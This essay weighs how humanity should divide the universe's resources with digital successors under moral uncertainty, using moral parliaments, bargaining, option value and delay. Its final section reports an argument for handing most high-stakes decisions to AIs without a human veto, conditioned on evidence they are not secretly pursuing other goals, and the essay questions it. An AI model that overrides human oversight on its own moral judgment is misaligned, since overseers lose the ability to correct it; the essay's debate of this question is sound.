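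Their example of a useful trade involves Jane, who gives equal credence to total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to create people. Spending half her savings on fertility treatment and half on contraception would achieve nothing on either theory, because the effects would cancel out. The two theories' representatives both see some value in malaria nets, so they agree to spend all her savings on nets. The human-centered and impartial views could waste resources in a similar way if one spent its share on creating successors and the other on preventing them.

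Plant objects that averaging lets a view you barely believe determine what you do. He compares two alternatives to saving one life for certain. The first is a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion lives. The second is converting someone to a religion that you think has a one-in-a-million chance of being true. If it is true, the conversion is worth as much as saving a billion lives. Averaging values both gambles at a thousand lives, but Plant finds the first reasonable and the second a mistake. On his approach, the religion controls only a millionth of your resources. Likewise, someone with 5% credence in the impartial view would give successors about 5% of the future, however many of them there could be.

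Unlike averaging, the approach also preserves permissions. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider George, who is deciding whether to buy his dream car or give his savings to charity. He mostly believes that he may do either, but has some credence in Peter Singer's view that he must give. The representative of the permissive view has no preference about how to spend her portion, so George may give everything or only the portion belonging to Singer's view. Similarly, a person who mostly believes that humanity may keep its resources or give most of them away could permissibly do either with the human-centered portion.

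With the linear human-centered view, Moral Marketplace Theory and the Nash solution with the worst-case disagreement point give humans the same share. With the satiable view and equal credences, the Nash solution gives humans about 1.1% of the resources, whereas the marketplace gives them half. Each representative in the marketplace starts with half the resources. That share would score about 0.992 on the satiable view, so its representative would refuse C, which scores 0.9. No other division benefits both sides, so humans keep half. The results differ because the Nash solution guarantees each view a fraction of the value it could have, while the marketplace guarantees it a fraction of the resources.

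Lloyd thinks resources are the fairer measure. In his example, J has 60% credence that health charities are best and 40% credence that charities for future generations are. If spending has diminishing returns on the health theory but not on the other, the Nash solution with a credence-weighted lottery as the default gives health only about half the money. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory should get less because it is risk-averse. His view seems fair enough for J's donations. But in the worked case, raising the human share from 1.1% to 50% would add only about 0.04 to the score on the satiable view and would take away nearly half of what the impartial view could have.

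It is also not obvious why credences should determine shares of resources at all, so that a theory with a 60% chance of being true gets 60% of them. We might expect a theory of moral uncertainty to produce the right division, as the Nash solution does, rather than assume it at the start. Kaczmarek and colleagues rely largely on the intuition that a torn donor should split her money in proportion to her credences, and point out that some large philanthropists already do something similar. Lloyd mentions evidence that such intuitions can mislead. Many investors offered four bond funds and one stock fund put four-fifths of their savings in bonds, but put four-fifths in stocks when offered four stock funds and one bond fund. He regards that as a bias, but finds that his intuition about moral uncertainty survives reflection much better.

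Choices that cannot be divided need a separate rule. Each representative gets a lottery ticket whose chance of winning equals the person's credence in the theory she represents, and the representatives can make contracts before the draw. If they can't agree, Kaczmarek and colleagues leave open whether the person should hold the lottery or choose the option most likely to win. One of them finds a real lottery plausible even when it carries a 10% chance that the person will have to push a man in front of a trolley, while another finds it very unattractive.

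This rule gives a different answer in the worked case. If A, B and C are the only options, each side expects 0.5 from an even lottery, so both agree on C and humans get 0.01%. If the same resources can be divided freely, humans get 50%. For a resource made up of many indivisible units, Lloyd suggests holding a separate lottery for each unit, which comes close to a proportional split when there are enough units. But he also lets the representatives trade before the draws, so the human-centered representative could give up most of her tickets in return for something she wanted more.

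The human-centered representative might accept a much smaller share of the universe in exchange for a veto over anything that could endanger humanity. The impartial representative would have good reason to agree, since she might lose very little by granting the veto and the resources could support vast numbers of successors. To make that trade, they would have to settle humanity's safety and the division of resources in a single negotiation.

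## Dividing resources so that both views do well

In chapter 13 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom proposed something close to giving up most of the universe in return for safety. He imagined an AI that discovers the moral truth and acts on it. If hedonistic utilitarianism were true, the AI might turn every galaxy it could reach into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Human brains are not the most efficient source of pleasure, so everyone would probably die. Bostrom preferred to set aside the Milky Way, where humans and other animals could flourish for billions of years, and let the AI convert the other hundred billion or so galaxies.

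Utilitarianism is true in this scenario, so moral uncertainty plays no part in it. Bostrom admits in the passage that anyone who prefers the preserve does not always put acting permissibly first. Haggstrom (2014) quotes and criticizes the passage in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*. Someone who is unsure between the impartial and human-centered views has a better reason to want a preserve, because humanity's survival may matter morally in its own right, but she still has to decide how large the preserve should be.

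Option C, which gives humans 0.01% of resources, is far more generous than Bostrom's proposal. *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organization that studies the long-term future, puts the number of galaxies people could ever affect at 20 billion. If all galaxies are about equally useful, Option C gives humans two million galaxies.

### How much to set aside

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that any division is possible. Let s be the share that goes to humans. The impartial view scores each division at 1 − s, and the satiable human-centered view scores it at s/(s + c), where c is the share that would half satisfy that view. Setting c at 1/90,000 gives option C its usual score of 0.9. With credence p in the human-centered view, credence q in the impartial view and a stakes ratio of k, the expected choiceworthiness of a division is

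EC(s) = p × s/(s + c) + q × k × (1 − s)

The first resources that humans receive add a lot to this total and later ones add less and less, while each costs the impartial view the same amount. The best share is the one at which the gain from a little more equals the cost:

s = √(pc/(qk)) − c

If this comes out negative, humans should get nothing. The table gives the results for equal credences.

| k | Best human share | Galaxies for humans, out of 20 billion | Score on the human-centered view |
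|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33% | 66 million | 0.997 |
| 100 | 0.032% | 6.4 million | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 0.002% | 440,000 | 0.67 |
| 90,000 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone with 90% credence in the human-centered view should give humans about 1% of the resources when k is 1, and should still give them something until k reaches 810,000.

If humanity needs some minimum share to survive, that requirement raises its share when the stakes ratio k is moderate and lowers it when k is high. Suppose the minimum is 0.01% and the two views have equal credence. For k up to 900, nothing changes, because the best share is already at least that large. Between 900 and 9,000, humans get exactly 0.01%, which is more than they would have had without the minimum. Above 9,000 they get nothing, because even the minimum share would lose more expected value on the species-neutral view than it would gain on the human-centered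 one.

Food and shelter require far less than 0.01% of the universe, since everyone alive today lives on one planet and the affectable universe has about 10²² stars. A minimum that high makes sense only if human safety depends on how much humans have compared with successors, as it might if humans had to defend their share.

The formula also makes a questionable assumption about very small shares. It scores the Milky Way alone at less than 0.00001, which is far too low for someone who thinks one galaxy is plenty. If that person scores the Milky Way alone at 0.9, then c is 1/180 billion, and at equal credences humans should keep something for any k below 180 billion. When k is a million, humans should keep about 47 galaxies. If the only options were A, B and C, the same person should choose B and leave humans nothing, because giving them two million galaxies would lose too much value on the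 impartial view. Some of the apparent fanaticism of averaging therefore comes from considering too few options.

This kind of compromise sacrifices little by either view's standards only if three conditions hold. A limited amount of resources must be enough to satisfy the human-centered view. That view must also be compatible with humans being a small minority or losing control of the future. Finally, the impartial view must not imply that the reserved share is a grave wrong.

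### Would humans be satisfied?

The 90% rating that Shulman and Bostrom give to C relies on the assumption that further resources do little for people who are already very rich. Mathers's *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out that Bostrom had earlier doubted this, suggesting in "Astronomical Waste" that people might invent expensive new ways of living much better. Both claims were tentative, so they do not strictly conflict.

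The answer probably depends on what people want the resources for. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to live on Earth or beyond. That future would fit inside the solar system, so anyone content with it needs much less than C provides.

People who would be content with a small share of the future might want more once they are rich. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) considers people who want some goods whose value to them falls steeply as they get more, and others that they never tire of. While they are poor, they spend most of their money on the first kind, and a small share of the future would give them most of what they want. Once they are very rich, they mainly want more of the second kind, and a small share no longer satisfies them. This is a reason to strike the bargain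 early. It is a weaker reason to doubt that the human-centered view is satiable, because someone's wish for a thousand more copies of herself is a personal taste, not a view about the value of humanity.

### Being a small minority

Some people who care about humanity want humans to be in charge. They might prefer a modest standard of living in a future that humans direct to wealth in one that others direct. C would probably disappoint them. Shulman and Bostrom note that if digital minds became an enormous majority, ordinary democratic principles would give them political control, including over taxes and property law.

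Suppose half of what a person values in A is that humans direct the future, and C provides none of that. C's score then falls from 0.9 to 0.45. At equal credences, C still has the highest expected choiceworthiness for any k between about 0.55 and 4,500. If human control were 95% of what the person valued in A, C would still rank highest for k between about 0.96 and 450. C does well under averaging despite the loss because securing the remaining 5% takes so little from the impartial view.

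The other methods favor the compromise in fewer cases. In a moral parliament with 60 human-centered delegates and 40 impartial ones, the human-centered group expects 0.6 without a deal, so it would reject a compromise that scores 0.45. Under the Nash solution with the worst-case disagreement point, C would win outright only up to a credence of 0.45 in the human-centered view, instead of 0.9.

Some people who want human control may want humans to govern the whole universe, which is impossible if successors run most of the future. Others may want humans to govern themselves, and a self-governing Milky Way would give them most of that, provided nobody could take it away.

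A person who thinks neither form of control would last may prefer never to create successors. Shulman and Bostrom cite the philosopher Nicholas Agar, who argues that humans have a moral reason, at least relative to their own species, to oppose creating beings whose claims would outweigh theirs. Once such beings exist, humans might owe them nearly everything, and not creating them avoids that obligation. But someone with substantial credence in the impartial view would give up a lot of expected value this way, since it amounts to choosing A.

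### Does it help that the other galaxies are full of happy minds?

Bostrom defends the preserve partly by arguing that the AI would still achieve nearly as much good "in fractional terms". Haggstrom thinks this is irrelevant because the other galaxies will be the same whichever way the decision goes, so only the Milky Way matters. It might hold 10²⁴ thriving beings as a preserve, or 10⁴⁵ even happier ones as hedonium. If utilitarianism is true, he argues, choosing the preserve is worse than every other wrong ever committed on Earth by many orders of magnitude. He compares defending that choice by pointing to the other galaxies to excusing a murder because seven billion other people are still alive.

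Haggstrom shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve, though he is not sure what he would do. He objects that nobody who chose it could claim to give morality great weight.

Haggstrom is right on total utilitarianism, because a galaxy's worth of happiness counts for just as much however many other galaxies there are. The small percentage matters only to someone who has decided, on other grounds, to limit each view's influence. If she sets k at 1, or bargains between the views, reserving one galaxy reduces what is available for the impartial view by only a 20-billionth. If she averages the views instead, and thinks humanity's secure survival is worth a hundred billion lives, reserving the galaxy gains the equivalent of at most 10¹¹ lives and loses about 10⁴⁵. She should then reserve nothing unless her credence in the impartial view is below about one in 10³⁴. Haggstrom's objection is therefore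 an example of the view with more at stake determining the decision.

His comparison with murder works less well against other versions of the impartial view. Unlike a murder victim, who exists and loses something, the 10⁴⁵ beings would never exist, so someone who agrees with Narveson that morality is not about making happy people will say that the preserve wrongs none of them. That reply no longer applies once successors are alive and need the resources.

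Mathers questions whether digital minds would turn resources into welfare more efficiently than humans do. Shulman and Bostrom list rapid copying among the reasons to expect super-beneficiaries, but a large number of digital minds is no evidence that they are more efficient. Mathers also finds little support for the claim that digital minds would need fewer resources to stay alive. If they were no more efficient than humans, the impartial view would lose nothing by setting aside a preserve for humans.

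Some theories that value only welfare favor setting aside some resources for humans even if successors turn resources into welfare far more efficiently. One such theory applies the idea behind prioritarianism to groups instead of individuals, so that additional welfare for a group adds less value the more welfare the group already has. If a group's contribution to the good is the square root of its total welfare, and successors get 120 times as much welfare from each unit of resources, the best division gives humans 1/121 of the resources, or about 0.8%. If successors get 10,000 times as much, the human share is about 0.01%, the same as in C. With logarithms instead of square roots, each group gets half.

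This theory denies that equal welfare always counts equally, so it departs from the impartial view. It also needs a principle for deciding what counts as a group. The theory becomes ordinary prioritarianism if every individual is a separate group, and the reason to protect humans disappears if humans and successors form one group. It can favor adding one moderately happy member to a small, privileged group over doubling the welfare of a vast, miserable group. Still, a person with some credence in the theory has a reason for a human reserve that does not depend on thinking humans are special.

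### Keeping the bargain once successors predominate

Shulman and Bostrom think it is fairly easy to describe a future in which humans and digital minds both do well, but harder to arrange things so that neither side later overruns the other.

Shulman and Bostrom use the example of a universal basic income, which governments might introduce to support people who lose their jobs to AI. If digital minds qualify and can copy themselves, the number of claimants could grow until an equal payment no longer keeps a human alive. Paying claimants according to how much they would benefit is no better for humans, because the money that buys one human a day of life might buy a digital mind a year. They conclude that protecting humans would require either treating humans more favorably than digital minds with equal status and greater need, or limiting how fast digital minds reproduce.

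Mathers denies that larger payments to humans would be discrimination. Many countries pay disability benefits to people who need more, and few people think this unfair to everyone else. If humans cost more to keep alive, the same reasoning supports paying them more. This is a good answer to the charge of discrimination, but not to the objection from the impartial view, which is about the cost.

Shulman and Bostrom defend the human share in a similar way, pointing out that societies already protect minorities that are expensive to support, including elderly and disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family. The royal family may be the closest comparison. If there were a million successors for every human, each human under C would have about a hundred times the resources of each successor. Successors who worked for bare subsistence might reasonably question whether humans deserved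 this.

To test whether a privilege is fair, Shulman and Bostrom ask whether we would accept it between non-digital minds in the same circumstances. They suggest two principles. The Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination, introduced earlier, is that what a mind runs on makes no difference to its moral status. The Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination is that two beings with the same functionality and conscious experience have the same moral status, however they came into existence. Under these principles, a brain emulation that thinks and feels exactly as a woman does has the same moral status as her, even though it was not born.

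Mathers objects that the substrate principle has a misleading name, because it protects only conscious minds. Someone who believes that consciousness requires biological neurons can accept the principle and still hold that no computer has any interests. This loophole doesn't affect the worked case, which assumes that successors are conscious, but in practice it could let people endorse the principle and ignore the minds it seems to protect.

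The principles also allow us to treat successors differently when they really are different. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could pour garden waste into a reactor and have a baby every few minutes. Any welfare system would soon go bankrupt, so governments would limit births, perhaps by requiring parents to put up enough money to support each child. If people could copy themselves, governments would also have to stop them from using copies to win elections, perhaps by making each person share one vote with all her copies. Since we would accept such rules for humans, we can fairly apply them to digital minds. These rules would make it much easier to maintain a human reserve.

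The differences between humans and digital minds do not justify reserving resources for humans. As Shulman and Bostrom say, a digital mind with a stronger claim than a human's does not lose that claim by being different. They defend the human share mainly as a hedge against moral uncertainty, which later decision-makers may not share. If those decision-makers are confident in the impartial view, they will see the reserve as a concession to a moral error.

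### Designing minds that agree

One way to make the bargain last is to create successors who want to keep it. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds who have very good lives and are motivated to uphold the relevant laws and to design later generations with the same motivation.

They wonder whether this would wrong these minds. Parents routinely teach children to respect existing institutions, but many people would object to engineering that respect into an embryo's genes. Critics such as Jürgen Habermas and Michael Sandel worry about this kind of control over a child's inclinations, which takes effect before the child has a mind to consult.

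Shulman and Bostrom see two differences between engineering a human's preferences and designing a digital mind's. Parents can leave a human embryo's genes alone, but a programmer may have to choose some preferences for a digital mind and might as well choose ones with good results. An engineered human might also have deeper desires that conflict with the added preference, and go through life feeling guilty or thwarted. A digital mind could be more unified, or could have a mild preference for respecting humans that does not interfere with anything else it wants.

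These points reduce the worry that such minds would be unhappy. It is less clear that their agreement would make the arrangement fairer, as Shulman and Bostrom suggest it would. Designers who could produce minds that gladly accept a human reserve of 0.01% could presumably also produce minds that gladly accept one of 99.99%, or slavery. Agreement that designers could have obtained for any terms is poor evidence that these terms are fair. Agreement would still make the bargain more stable, which gives a person who thinks the terms are fair on other grounds a good reason to want it.

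### Preventing extreme suffering

Shulman and Bostrom also include in any consensus policy the prevention of minds that turn resources into misery with superhuman efficiency. Such minds may be possible if others can produce happiness just as efficiently. Humans can thrive without creating minds that produce misery, and preventing them matters a great deal on total utilitarianism and many other views. Shulman and Bostrom would therefore accept some loss to humans to make such minds less likely.

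The impartial view gives strong reasons to include this in the bargain. If the same resources can produce as much misery as happiness, moving resources from miserable minds to happy ones gains twice as much as using the same amount of idle resources for happy minds. A utilitarian should then be willing to double the human share in C, to 0.02%, for a guarantee that another 0.01% of resources would support happy minds instead of miserable ones.

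The guarantee may matter even more on the human-centered view. Most people who care about humanity's survival also care whether anyone is being tortured. *No Easy Eutopia* considers theories on which good and bad each have an upper limit and count separately. Suppose one happy star system gets halfway to the limit on good, and an equally bad one gets halfway to the limit on bad. Then a single star system's worth of misery, out of 10²², keeps the whole future below half of the best achievable value, however happy everyone else is. To give C a score of 0.9, someone with a human-centered view of this kind would need to know that humans were safe and rich and also that the other 99.99% of resources contained almost no suffering. Humans with 0.01% of the resources might be unable to check.

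People who care mainly about reducing suffering have their own reasons to negotiate. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* describes future scenarios in which they could benefit from trade, and recommends tolerance, democracy, social stability and global governance as ways to encourage compromise.

### Trade between people

One person can divide her resources between views she finds credible, and people who hold different views could reach the same division by trading. In *Moral Trade*, Ord defines moral trade as an exchange after which both parties think that the world is better or that they have better met their moral obligations. In an example from *Convergence and Compromise*, Bob agrees to start recycling, which Annie cares about, if she stops littering, which he cares about.

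The same essay applies the idea to the far future. If most people wanted a common-sense utopia and a minority were total utilitarians, the majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted, because it would give up only what it values least. This is the same division Bostrom proposes, but it doesn't require anyone to be morally uncertain.

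Unlike hedging, which depends on credences, trade depends on what people control, so a view with many thoughtful defenders but no powerful ones might get nothing. Forethought therefore counts concentrated power as a major obstacle to trade, along with majority rule that lets the majority ban what a minority values. Advanced AI could remove some other obstacles by making contracts reliable and finding deals that people would miss.

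Two groups that both want as much as possible have less to gain from trading, just as averaging produces no compromise between the linear human-centered view and the impartial view. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) illustrates the limit with two groups that each own a galaxy. Even if they find a way of using both galaxies that gives each group 99.999% of what it wants, each has only doubled what it could have achieved alone. Similar values do not always help. Two people who agree that worship matters most but worship different gods have little to offer each other, and both might do better trading with an environmentalist.

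An option that is nearly ideal on both views would change this. Some human-centered views count digital minds with a human psychology as human. Suppose that, from the same resources, these minds get 60 times as much life as biological humans do, and the most efficient successors get 120 times as much. Filling the universe with humanlike digital minds would then be about as good on the impartial view as dividing it evenly between biological humans and the most efficient successors. On the linear human-centered view, it would be 120 times as good as that split, though a person who insists on biological humans does not have this option.

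Large numbers of people can also gain by agreeing to contribute to something they all value a little. The 2026 paper gives the example of a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each could fill hers with simulations of herself, which nobody else values, or with flourishing civilizations, which everyone values a thousandth as much as simulations of themselves. Acting alone, they all choose simulations. If they all agree to create civilizations instead, each gets a million times as much of something she values a thousandth as much, so she is a thousand times better off by her own standards. In another example, ten billion people share $100 trillion and value what they want for themselves five billion times as much as the common good. Coordination raises the amount they give to the common good from nothing to $99 trillion.

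This trade could do more for successors than a bargain between two fixed camps, because it needs each person to care about them only a little. But it could fail because each person gains by letting others pay. Forethought doubts that voluntary contracts can solve this, since people could even change their own values so that they no longer wanted the common good and nobody asked them to contribute. It expects taxation to work better. Humans may also agree to fund only minds like their own, even if other kinds of mind would be happier, which would serve human-centered views but give the impartial view much less than it could have had.

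### What threats do to the bargain

People who can trade can also make threats. In an example from *Convergence and Compromise*, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice does not, so she threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never been involved.

Threats that people carry out do damage out of proportion to the resources they use. If suffering counts a hundred times as heavily as happiness, spending 1% of resources on carrying out threats would cancel all the value of the other 99%. Even if nobody carries out a threat, decent people may lose much of what they have to extortion because they are less willing than others to make threats. The essay recommends trying hard to prevent such threats, even if this requires some sacrifice, but leaves open whether everyone would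 agree to a legal system that reliably did so.

Both views are vulnerable to extortion. Someone who cares about every happy or miserable mind can be threatened by anyone who has spare computers and doesn't share that concern, because a threat to create suffering is easy to make and frightens her a lot. The human-centered view is vulnerable because what it values is in one place. Whoever could destroy a preserve in the Milky Way could demand almost anything from the people living there, and the smaller their share of resources, the less they could do to stop it. That is a reason to reserve more for humans than they need to live comfortably, or to use part of the reserve for protection that successors cannot easily remove.

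## Delay, irreversibility and the value of learning more

Successors who vastly outnumber humans may not keep a bargain that humans made before creating them. One response is to make no bargain yet, and to create no successors until people understand the moral question better. The case for this has four premises:

1. Nobody can undo the replacement of humanity.
2. People who hold off now can still create successors later.
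3. In the meantime, people may learn which moral view is right.
4. Waiting costs little.

So humans should keep the resources for now. This differs from option A in the worked case, which gives humans everything permanently.

Economists call the advantage of keeping a choice open *option value*. If humans still held everything, they could later choose B or C. Under B, no humans would be left to reconsider. Under C, humans could later give up their remaining 0.01%, but they probably couldn't take back the rest from successors who were living on it.

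### What moral knowledge is worth

Keeping a choice open is useful only if the person choosing might learn something that would change her decision. *Moral Uncertainty* defines *moral information* as anything that should change a person's degree of belief in a fundamental moral claim, such as an argument, an experience or an intuition. The value of this information is the expected choiceworthiness of the decision she would make with it, minus that of the best decision she could make without it.

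The formula comes from ordinary decisions. Jonny can rent a stall at the beach for $10. He will make $50 from ice cream if the day is sunny and nothing if it rains, and he thinks the two are equally likely. Renting the stall therefore earns him $15 on average, after rent. If he knew the weather, he would rent it only on a sunny day and earn $20 on average, so a perfect forecast is worth $5 to him. A forecast that is right 90% of the time is worth $2.50. A forecast is worth nothing if he would rent the stall regardless, or if he is unwilling to rent it at all.

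MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord apply the formula to the head of a foundation who is choosing between malaria nets and a campaign for cage-free hens. She has 1% credence that the hens' conditions matter, but if they do, the campaign does 38 times as much good as the nets. Perfect moral knowledge would be worth about 27% of her budget. If she thinks philosophers' arguments lead to the right moral answer 90% of the time, consulting philosophers is worth 18.5% of her budget. At 75% it is worth 2.9%, and at 70% it is worth nothing, because she would buy the nets whatever they concluded.

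The worked case assumes equal credence in the satiable human-centered view and the impartial view, and a stakes ratio k of 1. A and B each score 0.5, and C scores about 0.95. Someone who knew which view was right would choose the best option under that view and score 1. Perfect knowledge therefore raises the score by 0.5 if only A and B are available, but by only about 0.05 if C is available too. The table extends this to less reliable sources of moral information.

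| How often the source is right | Value if only A and B are available | Value if C is also available |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 95% | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| 90% | 0.4 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0 |

When C is available, a source that is right 90% of the time has no value to her, because she would choose C whichever view it supported. If it supported the human-centered view, her credence in that view would rise to 90%, and C would still beat A by 0.91 to 0.90. If it supported the impartial view, C would beat B by a wider margin.

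Compromise and waiting are therefore partial substitutes. Someone who must choose between A and B has good reason to postpone the decision, but gains little by waiting if C is also available. The linear human-centered view is an exception, because on that view C is no better than A or B at equal credences, and perfect knowledge keeps its full value of 0.5. People who think that more humans are always better thus have the most to gain from waiting.

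Nearly all of the remaining 0.05 comes from the chance that the satiable view is right, because C already achieves almost all the value possible under the impartial view. Choosing C now and switching to B later would therefore gain almost none of the value of learning more.

### What a year of delay costs

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many lives are forgone by delaying the settlement of our local supercluster. If advanced technology could run simulated human minds on the energy of the supercluster's stars, each second of delay would forgo about 10²⁹ lives. Even if only biological humans could live there, the loss would be more than ten trillion lives a second.

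Bostrom concluded that total utilitarians should prioritize safety over speed, even though these numbers seem to make speed urgent. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of years or decades wastes only a tiny fraction of what they offer. Existential risk, the risk of extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential, threatens all of it. Lowering that risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

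Christiano (2013) argued in *Astronomical waste* that, because the universe is more than ten billion years old, a year's delay is very unlikely to reduce its accessible value by more than about one part in ten billion. Estimates from the expansion of space are similar. Expansion carries about three galaxies a year permanently out of reach, and the region people could affect shrinks by roughly one part in five billion a year.

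When k is 1, a loss of this size hardly matters. At the higher rate, waiting a thousand years would reduce the value at stake on the impartial view by one part in five million, far less than even the 0.05 that perfect knowledge would add.

When k is very large, the loss from delay is no longer small. At equal credences, knowing the true view can never be worth more than about 0.5, because averaging already favors B and the knowledge helps only if the human-centered view turns out to be right. But the loss from delay rises in proportion to k. Perfect knowledge is worth waiting about 5,000 years for if k is a million, about six months if k is ten billion, and about two days if k is a trillion. High enough stakes under one theory can therefore outweigh the case for waiting, just as they can outweigh the case for compromise.

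Delay harms people alive now in a different way. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day, many of whom advanced AI might save by curing disease and aging. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. Launching superintelligence immediately would then raise their life expectancy unless the risk of killing everyone was above about 97%. When the model allows safety research to lower the risk over time, the best delay is usually between zero and a few years, though it can be much longer if the initial risk is very high. Bostrom recommends developing the technology quickly and then perhaps pausing briefly before full deployment. The mathematician Olle Häggström considers the paper a case for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

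The paper considers only the interests of people who already exist and sets aside the moral status of digital minds, so it addresses when to build superintelligence but not who should receive the resources of other galaxies. People could perhaps use AI to cure diseases this decade and decide later how to divide those resources.

If the two decisions could not be separated, waiting would do a lot of harm. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8% of a population of 8 billion. Suppose that superintelligence would prevent all these deaths, that both views count them, and that each view has the equivalent of 8 billion lives at stake, so that k is 1. When only A and B are available, perfect knowledge gains 0.5, which would justify waiting about 64 years. When C is available, the gain falls to 0.05, which would justify waiting about six years.

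How much these deaths matter on a human-centered view depends on which human things a person values. Someone who cares about the human species can wait centuries without losing much of what she cares about, but someone loyal to her parents and friends would lose them in that time.

### Could waiting become permanent?

Waiting keeps the choice open only if people remain willing and able to choose B or C later. Bostrom describes several ways in which a pause in AI development could become a permanent ban. A political campaign for the pause might stigmatize the idea of superintelligence, and enforcing it might require a powerful global authority. People might also intend to go ahead eventually but keep deciding to wait a little longer. Or the people in charge might always be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting, with each group handing over to another that has its own reasons for delay.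 He thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, but he worries more about cases where a single developer or an international body controls the timing.

Even a modest risk that delay becomes permanent undermines the case for waiting. Suppose people who wait will learn the true moral view and act on it unless the delay becomes permanent, in which case humans keep everything. With equal credences and k at 1, waiting scores 1 if the delay ends and 0.5 if it becomes permanent. Choosing C now scores 0.95, so it is better than waiting if the risk of permanent delay is above 10%. If k is 100, that threshold falls to about 0.1%.

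For someone who takes the impartial view seriously, choosing to "keep the resources for now" favors the human-centered view, because it carries out that view's preferred option immediately and only promises to act on the impartial view later.

The delay could also fail in the opposite direction. Bostrom warns that a pause might push development underground or toward less scrupulous developers. Those developers might create successors anyway and leave humans with no reserve.

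An agreed deadline would help. People could commit to C if they had not settled the moral question within, say, fifty years. The worst result of waiting would then be C fifty years late, rather than A forever. But the people in power at the deadline would have to keep the commitment, and they could just as easily make the swimmer's excuse.

### Whether reflection by humans is a fair test

Past moral errors give some reason to expect moral learning. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord note that earlier generations defended slavery and the subjection of women with moral views that were common at the time, and that it would be surprising if the present generation were the first to get morality broadly right. They estimate that the world probably spends less than 0.05% of its income on working out what people ought to do. To judge whether more study would help, they suggest looking at how often past study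 has changed one's mind and how much those changes improved one's decisions.

They also say that self-interest, conformity and attachment to the status quo make people slower to change their moral beliefs than they should be. If only humans, who stand to keep the resources, decide whether successors' welfare counts equally, all three biases favor the human-centered view.

Suppose that human reflection always endorses the human-centered view when that view is right, and also endorses it half the time when the impartial view is right. A person who began with equal credences should then raise her credence in the human-centered view only to 67% after an endorsement. With k at 1, A beats C only if that credence is above about 91%. If human reflection endorsed the impartial view, she could be certain of it, because people would have reached that conclusion against their own interests, but moving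 from C to B would then gain only 0.0001. Waiting could be much better than C only if reflection concluded that humanity has a special claim, and humans have most reason to distrust that verdict when they reach it by themselves.

Including successors in the discussion would not automatically make it fair, since they would have their own interests. Their testimony, like their agreement to a human reserve, would also be weak evidence if designers had chosen their moral dispositions.

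A small community of successors could still give people moral information, since living beside artificial minds might change their views more than another century of argument about imaginary ones. But the experiment would not be fully reversible, because conscious successors would have moral claims from the moment they existed, and switching them off could amount to killing them.

As Gloor suggested, some people may not have decided what they care about. Time could still help them decide, but no process of reflection would be more or less accurate for them, so the calculations above would not apply.

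### Successors who might feel nothing

Someone who is certain of the impartial view still has a reason to wait if she doubts that successors would be conscious, because handing the universe to unfeeling machines would waste it.

Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the successors people now know how to build would be conscious. On the impartial view, B scores 1 if they are conscious and 0 if they are not. A scores about 0.008, since humans get only 1/120 as much life from the same resources. Choosing B now scores 0.5 on average. If she first learned whether the successors were conscious, she could choose A if they were not, but this would raise her average only to 0.504.

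Waiting is worth much more if it lets people build *different* successors. If another century of research raised the chance that the successors would be conscious from 50% to 90%, B's expected score would rise by 0.4. Over a million years, cosmic expansion would put only about 0.02% of the currently reachable galaxies out of reach.

The possibility of suffering makes even a simple test valuable. Suppose the successors have a 60% chance of living well, a 20% chance of feeling nothing and a 20% chance of being as miserable as they would otherwise be happy. B then scores 0.4, and finding out first would raise the average to about 0.6.

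Option C is not a substitute for waiting, because it gives 99.99% of resources to the same machine successors. If they feel nothing, C is nearly as bad as B on the impartial view. C protects against being wrong about whether successors' welfare counts morally, but it does almost nothing if they have no welfare. This is the strongest argument for delay, and people on both sides of the moral question can accept it.

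### Handing the decision to AIs

People might learn faster with help from AIs. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a personal guest post for Forethought, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that humans should eventually let AIs make most high-stakes decisions. Handing over decisions is different from handing over resources, since AIs in charge could still set aside the solar system for humans, as the post suggests.

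The post argues that AIs could be more virtuous and much more intelligent than people, and fast enough to keep up with rapid technological change. They should also be willing to revise their values in response to moral argument, because AIs that locked in the values of the twenty-first century would preserve its mistakes. They should find and act on the moral facts if there are any, and otherwise act on a compromise between the views that people would hold after careful reflection.

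Bentham's Bulldog sets conditions for the handoff. There should be strong evidence that the AIs are not secretly pursuing other goals. The AIs should be good at philosophy, have stable preferences that change only for good reasons, and not want to lock in their current values. They should also have made good decisions when less was at stake. For a period, humans should make the big decisions with AI advice.

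AIs could act only as advisers, leaving the final decision to people. Bentham's Bulldog objects that people would probably ignore any conclusion they disliked, just as many who decide that eating meat is wrong go on eating it. By the reasoning in *Moral Uncertainty*, advice they ignored would have no value, because it wouldn't change what they did. The post also compares a human veto to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen.

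The chess comparison leaves out the main difficulty, which is checking whether the AI is right. Carlsen's wins show that he is better than a beginner, but nobody has a comparable test for an AI's views on the value of humanity. Bentham's Bulldog proposes surveying professional philosophers and designing philosophy benchmarks, which could show that an AI argues well. But philosophers disagree about population ethics and partiality, so they could not confirm its answers to the questions that matter most here.

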